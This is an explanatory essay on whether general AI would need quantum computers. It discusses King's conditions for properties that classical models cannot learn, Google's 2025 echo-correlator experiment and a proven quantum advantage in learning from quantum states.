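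Here an AI can't rely on fifty years of good measurements, so a quantum simulation might be the only source of accurate training data. But the simulation needs a large fault-tolerant machine. Rubin and colleagues, who designed it, estimated in 2024 that it would take about a hundred times as many Toffoli gates as a simulation of FeMoco. Fusion researchers can already get approximate answers from classical models, so a quantum computer would have to be accurate enough to improve their designs.

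Spiropulu and Neven expect quantum computers to be needed most for calculating how systems change over time. Classical methods can sometimes approximate a molecule in its lowest energy state, but a changing system often builds up entanglement that these methods can't simulate. Such calculations are a sensible place to look for tasks closed to classical AI, although many everyday changes, such as a ball rolling downhill, can be predicted without quantum calculations.

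### When the AI would need a quantum computer for every prediction

Training data is not enough if each new case is as hard as the last. King describes a family of quantum systems that grow in size, with more adjustable parameters in larger systems. A property of these systems might be closed to classical AI if it meets three conditions:

- **Signal:** A quantum computer can calculate the property efficiently. In particular, the value must not become so tiny that measuring it takes an exponential number of runs.
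- **Verifiable:** There is a definite right answer, which at least an ideal quantum computer could check.
- **Typically complex:** The property is hard to compute classically for randomly chosen parameters, so hard cases are common and easy to produce.

The last condition is stricter than the usual one in computer science, where a few rare cases can be enough for a problem to count as hard. An AI that predicts 99.9% of molecules correctly would be very useful even if someone could construct a molecule it got wrong. King concludes that if all three conditions hold, a classical model of reasonable size might be unable to learn the property even from quantum-generated data. It would then need a quantum computer for each prediction as well as for training.

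In a second essay, *Quantum Algorithms: A Call To Action*, he warns against the common mistake of treating a signal as hard for classical programs when it barely varies from circuit to circuit. In many random quantum circuits, the average result of a measurement is almost the same for every circuit. A classical program can then do very well by always giving the typical value, just as a forecaster in a desert can do well by always predicting sunshine.

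### Google's echo experiment

King's first example of such a signal is an experiment that Abanin and colleagues at Google reported in 2025. It measured out-of-time-order correlators, which show how a small disturbance spreads through a quantum system. The basic experiment resembles an echo:

1. The machine runs a random circuit on its qubits, which entangles them.
2. It disturbs one qubit with an extra gate.
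3. It runs the circuit backwards.
4. It measures a different qubit.

Without the disturbance, running the circuit backwards would return every qubit to its starting state. The measured qubit still returns to its starting state unless the disturbance has reached the part of the system that affects it, in which case the result changes. Averaging the results over many runs gives the correlator.

Google's team also measured a second-order correlator, which involves running the echo twice with an extra operation on the measured qubit in between. The double echo lets many more paths through the circuit interfere, and some of their contributions add up. To confirm this, the researchers inserted random gates that scrambled the signs of the contributions, and the measured values changed substantially. The signal also still differed between circuits after ordinary measurements had become nearly identical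 across them, so a program that always gave the typical value would miss these differences.

The Willow processor took about 2.1 hours per 65-qubit circuit. The researchers estimated that Frontier, one of the world's fastest supercomputers, would need 3.2 years, about 13,000 times as long. They could check the method on smaller circuits that classical computers can simulate, and another quantum computer could repeat the larger ones.

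The estimated classical running time of 3.2 years is much shorter than the 10²⁵ years for sampling. A classical method 100 times faster than the one in the estimate would reduce it to about 12 days. Better classical algorithms have already greatly reduced the advantage of Google's 2019 sampling experiment. The result is therefore good evidence of an advantage over the classical methods the team considered, but it doesn't prove that no fast classical method exists.

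The comparison also doesn't establish that AI has to fail. It was with programs that calculate the correlator from the circuit, and a trained model might find a pattern that those programs don't use. King's argument suggests that it wouldn't if the signal is hard to calculate classically for typical circuits, but that hardness is still a conjecture, as it is for factoring.

Spiropulu and Neven call the correlator the first known AI-relevant algorithm for which a quantum computer outperformed classical supercomputers. They consider it relevant to AI because similar calculations could help interpret magnetic resonance data. But the 65-qubit circuits were random, and their correlators have no practical use. King sees such artificial models as a first step and thinks researchers should next find out how common these signals are in nature.

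### Learning directly from quantum states

The advantages described so far rely on unproven assumptions about classical algorithms. *Quantum advantage in learning from experiments* (2022), by Huang and colleagues, proves an advantage without such assumptions, in the number of times a scientist has to repeat an experiment to learn about an unknown quantum state.

In a conventional experiment, the scientist measures each copy of the state separately and gives the results to a classical computer. With a quantum memory, the scientist can store two copies and measure them together.

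A single qubit shows why this helps. One measurement can test whether the qubit is 0 or 1, and another can test whether its amplitudes for 0 and 1 have the same sign or opposite signs, but on a single copy, either measurement destroys the information needed for the other. A joint measurement on two copies can reveal both whether their values agree and whether their signs agree, without revealing the values or signs themselves. If each copy has a 90% chance of giving 0, the values agree 82% of the time, and if the chance is 50%, they agree half the time. The rate of agreement therefore shows how strongly the qubit favours one value, but not which one, since a 10% chance of 0 also leads to 82% agreement.

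A system of n qubits has 4ⁿ properties of this kind, including those that involve several qubits at once. Joint measurements on pairs of copies can estimate the strength of all of them, and the number of pairs needed grows only in proportion to n. Huang and colleagues proved that when copies are measured one at a time, the number needed in the hardest cases grows as 2ⁿ, which is about a million for 20 qubits and about 10³⁰ for 100.

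They also tested the idea on a Google processor with up to 40 qubits and 1,300 gates, enough to hold two copies of a 20-qubit state. The machine was noisy, but the joint measurements still gave a substantial advantage.

No amount of classical computing can close this gap, because the missing information never reaches the classical computer. Spiropulu and Neven conclude that parts of the physical world are invisible without a quantum computer when time to collect samples is limited. They suggest, for example, that quantum sensors could help physicists search for dark matter.

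In the 2022 experiment, however, the processor itself prepared the states it learned about. To learn about nature this way, scientists would need sensors that pick up a quantum state from the outside world and a way to transfer it intact into a quantum computer. Spiropulu and Neven acknowledge that both still need work. The theorem also does not cover text, images or other data that already consist of ordinary bits, so a classical AI is at no disadvantage with them.

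Even with such sensors, the AI could be classical. The quantum memory would be part of an instrument that performs the joint measurements and returns bits. The AI would choose the experiments and interpret the results, as a human physicist would.

### What general AI would have to be able to do

People can't factor a 617-digit number, predict a 65-qubit echo or store a quantum state in their heads. An AI that only had to match people could send these tasks to a quantum computer, which would count as an outside tool under the settlement rule proposed earlier.

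A higher standard changes the answer:

| Standard for general AI | Would it need a quantum computer? |
|---|---|
| Do most of the intellectual work that people do | No, as far as anyone knows |
| Match scientists who have all their equipment | It would need access to one wherever the scientists rely on one |
| Do every computation that physics makes feasible | Yes, if factoring or another such task is hard for classical machines |

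The middle standard could matter if quantum computers become routine laboratory tools. An AI without access to them would be at a disadvantage in some fields, but so would a human scientist. Losing access would stop some of their work but would not make either of them less intelligent.

A classical AI may also be able to avoid the calculation. An AI looking for a better superconductor, for example, could propose a hundred materials for a laboratory to make and test, even if it couldn't predict exactly how any of them would behave. As King points out, a material that works confirms the prediction behind it, and the quantum process takes place in the material itself during the test. Testing may be slower and more expensive than a quantum simulation, and it can't cover conditions that a laboratory can't create, but a company looking for one good material doesn't need to predict how every candidate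 behaves.

Under the all-tasks standard, general AI needs quantum computers almost by definition. If a task is feasible only on a quantum computer, a system that must do every feasible task has to include or use one. A classical AI that outperformed every human scientist would still not count as general, because it couldn't factor RSA-2048. Humans would fail the standard for the same reason.
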